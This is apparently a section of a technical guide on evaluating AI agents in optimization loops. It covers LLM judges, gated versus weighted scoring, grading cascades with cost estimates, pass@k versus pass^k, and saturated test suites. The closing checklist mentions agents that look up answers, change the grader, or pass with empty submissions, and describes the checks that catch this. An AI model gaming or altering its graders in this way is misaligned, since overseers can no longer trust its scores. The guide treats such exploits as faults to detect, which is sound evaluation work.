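The evidence on tool-using judges is mixed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which judges that examined an agent's whole trajectory agreed with experts about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for judges given simple prompts. But in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents judged code for converting neuroscience data. Without an expert solution to refer to, their ratings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a human rater's. The correlation between two human raters was 0.61.

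Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, measured such a judge's errors on financial spreadsheets that agents had built from scratch. The judge missed 3.4% of the violations in examples with one planted fault, but 11.1% of those that experts found in agents' real spreadsheets. Testing a judge on planted faults can therefore overstate how well it works.

Asking the same judge several times is rarely the best use of extra money. In *GenScale*, five judgements per item instead of one raised the correlation with human opinion only from 0.812 to 0.832 and left the ranking of seven models unchanged. Extra judges also take time. In *Taming Scylla* (2026), which tested coding agents on a very simple task, three judges took 128 to 178 seconds per run, while the agents took 25 to 41 seconds.

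### Gates and weighted sums

Anthropic lists three ways to combine grader results. A task can require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two. In a mixed scheme, candidates must pass the essential checks, and a weighted sum ranks those that do.

Suppose a loop is choosing between three versions of a login page. Function counts for 40% of the score, security for 20%, and polish (clear wording and layout) for 40%.

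| Version | Function | Security | Polish | Weighted sum | Security gate, then weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 1.0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B: polished, but accepts an empty password | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | Rejected |
| C: fairly plain | 1.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The weighted sum selects B because its polish adds more to the score than its security failure subtracts. The gate rejects B regardless of its other scores. A gate alone couldn't choose between A and C, so the loop still needs the weighted sum after the gate.

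Giving security more weight would make B lose here, but an insecure version could still win in other cases. If security has weight w, a secure version that fails at everything else scores w, and an insecure version that is otherwise perfect scores 1 − w. The secure version is sure to win only if w is above one half. Two requirements can't both have more than half the weight, so a task with two essential requirements needs gates.

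Other formulas fall between a gate and a weighted sum. They lower the score sharply for a severe weakness but let strengths offset a moderate one. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model must extract a name and an email address, and its score is the average of the two grades. An answer with the wrong email address can still score up to 0.5. Multiplying the grades, which OpenAI's formulas also allow, would give it zero. *DRBench Pro* (2026) scores research reports by the geometric mean of breadth and depth, which is the square root of their product. A report with 0.9 for breadth and 0.1 for depth gets 0.3, whereas a plain average would give 0.5.

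*MBABench-2.0* shows that a weighted sum and a gate can give very different results on the same work. Its rubric has 129 criteria, most of them about structure, formulas and presentation. Correct final figures carry only about 10% of the weight, and submitting the input file unchanged would earn about 50 points out of 100. One Claude model averaged 90.1 points at its highest reasoning setting. Poeltl and colleagues also set a pass rule that requires every final figure to be right and allows only a few violations of the other criteria. No agent passed more than 16% of the tasks under this rule. On one task, only one agent got all 130 answers right, but it failed because its spreadsheet broke when key inputs changed and couldn't easily cover a different period.

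The rule allows a few violations because gates also compound the grader's errors. The judge wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that a spreadsheet met. If all 109 criteria it graded had to pass, and its errors were independent, a perfect spreadsheet would pass only about 14% of the time (0.9818^109). Allowing between one and three violations at each of four levels of importance raises the figure to 94.6%. But it also lets some flawed spreadsheets through, so Poeltl and colleagues treat their pass rates as upper bounds.

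Several judges can form a gate too. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests panels that accept a database query only if every judge approves it. Suppose each of three judges passes 90% of good queries and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the panel passes 73% of the good queries and 0.8% of the bad ones. If they all make the same errors, the panel costs three times as much as one judge and still passes 90% of the good queries and 20% of the bad ones.

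A hard gate can also leave a search with no way to rank early candidates if they all fail and get the same score. Combining the large penalties and partial credit that Google Cloud recommends avoids this, because failing candidates can get different scores but still rank below passing ones. Only candidates that pass the gate should be eligible for release.

### A cascade with assumed prices

A cascade sends every candidate to a cheap grader and only some on to more expensive ones. Suppose a loop produces 10,000 candidates. Tests reject 7,000, and an LLM judge passes 1,200 of the remaining 3,000. People then check random samples of the judge's passes and rejects.

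| Stage | Verdicts | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 |
| Judge | 3,000 | $0.10 | $300 |
| People, on the judge's passes | 60 of 1,200 | $50 | $3,000 |
| People, on the judge's rejects | 40 of 1,800 | $50 | $2,000 |
| Total | | | $5,400 |

Human review of all 10,000 candidates would cost $500,000. Human review still accounts for 93% of the cascade's cost. Skipping the tests and sending every candidate to the judge would add only $600, so the tests are worth having mainly because they catch faults the judge misses.

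These figures exclude the cost of producing the candidates, which can be much larger. Poeltl and colleagues spent over $57,000 on about 2,000 attempts, or roughly $28 each. At that price, 10,000 candidates would cost about $280,000, and it would make little sense to save money on the graders.

If people find that 48 of the 60 accepted candidates they review are good, the estimate is 80%. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 5 points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. The full set of 1,200 accepted candidates would therefore include about 960 good ones, and plausibly between 840 and 1,080. Halving the margin would take 240 reviews, four times as many, at a total cost of $12,000.

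The 40 rejects give an estimate of how much good work the judge rejects. If 4 of them turn out to be good, that suggests about 180 of the judge's 1,800 rejects are good, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 415. Together, the two samples also give the judge's error rates on work that has passed the tests. It accepts 960 of about 1,140 good candidates (84%) and 240 of about 1,860 bad ones (13%). A team that checked only the accepted work would find 80% of it good whether the judge had rejected 180 good candidates or none.

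The rejected candidates can also show why the judge fails good work. If all four good ones used the same unexpected method, the rubric probably requires a particular approach and needs rewording. If the sample contains no good rejects, up to about 7% of all rejects, or about 130 candidates, could still be good.

The cascade still misses several kinds of error, including good candidates that fail the tests, because nobody looks at the 7,000 that failed. If 5% of them are good, the tests have discarded 350 good candidates, nearly twice as many as the judge did. Moving 20 of the reviews to this group would give a 64% chance of finding at least one good candidate.

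The sample can also miss rare faults. If 12 of the 1,200 accepted candidates have a serious security flaw, there is a 54% chance that none of them is in the sample of 60. A security gate or a targeted search is better at finding such flaws. If the human reviewers can't see a fault either, no sample of this kind will reveal it. The estimate describes the accepted candidates as a group, so if the loop will release only the highest scorer, people should review that one as well.

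Another kind of cascade accepts a cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts and passes the rest to a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this with Jev, a fast model that returns a verdict and a probability but no explanation. Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements. GPT-6 cost 277 times as much and was 1.7 points more accurate.

Such cascades save money but add little accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a similar model with LLM judges on work that people had already graded. Even with the best possible confidence thresholds, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. On the verdicts where Jev was most confident and wrong, the inexpensive LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. A second stage can correct only the errors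 it doesn't share with the first, so a different kind of check, such as running the program, is likely to help more than another language model reading the same text.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that confidence thresholds that work when a judge chooses between two answers can fail when it has to pick the best of several.

### One success in k trials, or k in a row

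Agents vary from trial to trial, so a loop also has to decide how to combine the results of repeated trials. Anthropic describes two measures. The measure pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k trials, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials.

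| Trials (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 6% |

The choice between pass@k and pass^k can change which version a loop keeps. Suppose version A succeeds in 60% of its trials on every task, and version B always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest. With five trials per task, A has a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%, while B scores 70% on both.

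A loop should use pass@k when one success is enough and a grader can reliably recognize it. In a search for a mathematical construction, for example, a program can check each attempt and discard the failures. A loop should use pass^k when every attempt reaches a user, as in customer service. A customer who receives a wrong refund is not helped if the agent would have succeeded on another try. For a coding assistant that gives the developer one patch, Anthropic suggests pass@1, the ordinary success rate.

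Pass@k and pass^k both magnify the grader's errors. If a grader passes 5% of failed trials at random, an agent that never succeeds will have a pass@10 of about 40%. If the grader fails 5% of successful trials at random, a perfect agent will have a pass^10 of about 60%. A team should therefore measure the grader's error rates before using a large k.

### Capability suites, regression suites and saturation

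Anthropic recommends separate suites of tasks for capability and regression testing. A capability suite measures what an agent is learning to do, so it should consist of tasks the agent mostly fails at first. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. Descript, the video-editing company, runs the two separately.

In a loop, the capability suite provides the score to optimize, and the regression suite works best as a gate. Adding the two scores would let new abilities offset broken old ones. If every task counts equally, a version that solves eight new tasks but breaks five old ones that users relied on looks like an improvement.

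A regression gate has to allow for chance. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of 200 tasks, it will fail at least one of them in 87% of runs. Rejecting any new version that fails a task would therefore block most versions that are just as reliable as the old one. But retrying a failed task until it passes would hide intermittent faults. A reasonable rule is to run each failed task perhaps 20 more times with both the old and new versions, and to reject the new one if it fails clearly more often.

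A capability suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task, so the score can't rise. Progress becomes hard to see even before that point. If a new version halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the score rises by only five points. On 100 tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the team can't tell this improvement from luck.

Anthropic says Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at short tasks and didn't measure the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built new tests that measured those gains.

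The few tasks still unsolved in a nearly saturated suite are the most likely to be faulty, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested.

When a suite is close to saturation, the team can move its tasks to the regression suite and write harder ones to replace them. Switching from pass@k to pass^k can also leave room for improvement on the old tasks. An agent with a 90% success rate has a pass@3 of 99.9% but a pass^3 of 73%, so a loop could still improve its consistency.

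### When to stop and repair the grader

Once a grader stops tracking quality, further rounds favor outputs that exploit its faults. The team should run the following checks, starting with the cheapest, at fixed intervals and before reporting any gain. If a check finds a fault, the team should pause the loop and make the repair before doing anything else.

1. Grade submissions of known quality. If a reference solution fails, loosen or correct the check that rejected it. If an empty submission passes, add a check for evidence that the agent did the work.

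2. Look for tasks that no trial has ever passed. If a frontier model has failed one in all of 100 trials, check the task for faults, then rewrite its instructions or its tests, or remove it.

3. Grade the same 20 or 30 candidates twice. If many verdicts change, make the criteria more specific, or use a judge with more consistent verdicts. Hajizada and colleagues graded the same notebooks five times and found that GPT-4.1 gave 65% of students the same total every time, while the newer GPT-5 did so for only 13%.

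4. Read the transcripts behind the largest gains. If an agent looked up the answer or changed the grader, close that route and rerun every trial that could have used it.

5. Compare the selection score with a held-out score. If only the selection score is rising, grade the current winner on new tasks of the same kind. If its score falls, replace the old tasks or add many more. If its score holds up but experts rate the work poorly, add a test for the exploit or rewrite the criterion that rewards it.

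6. Compare the latest human review with the previous one. In the cascade, a fall from 48 good candidates out of 60 to 36 would be too large to blame on chance, while a fall to 45 would not. After a large fall, collect the bad candidates that passed, add checks for their faults, and calibrate the judge again with fresh labels. If reviewers find more good work among the rejects, look for a test or criterion that demands one particular approach.

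7. Check how much room the suite has left. If the pass rate is within a few points of its ceiling, add harder tasks.

8. Compare offline scores with live results. If the scores rise while users undo more of the agent's work or complain more often, add a sample of the live failures to the tests.

After repairing the grader, the team should regrade earlier candidates, including some that the old grader rejected, because the best one may have changed. The loop can then continue from the version that scores highest. Scores from before and after the repair aren't comparable, so the team should score both versions with the repaired grader before reporting a gain. The team should also add the bad candidates that exposed the fault to the known submissions in the first check, to show whether a later change to the grader lets them through again.
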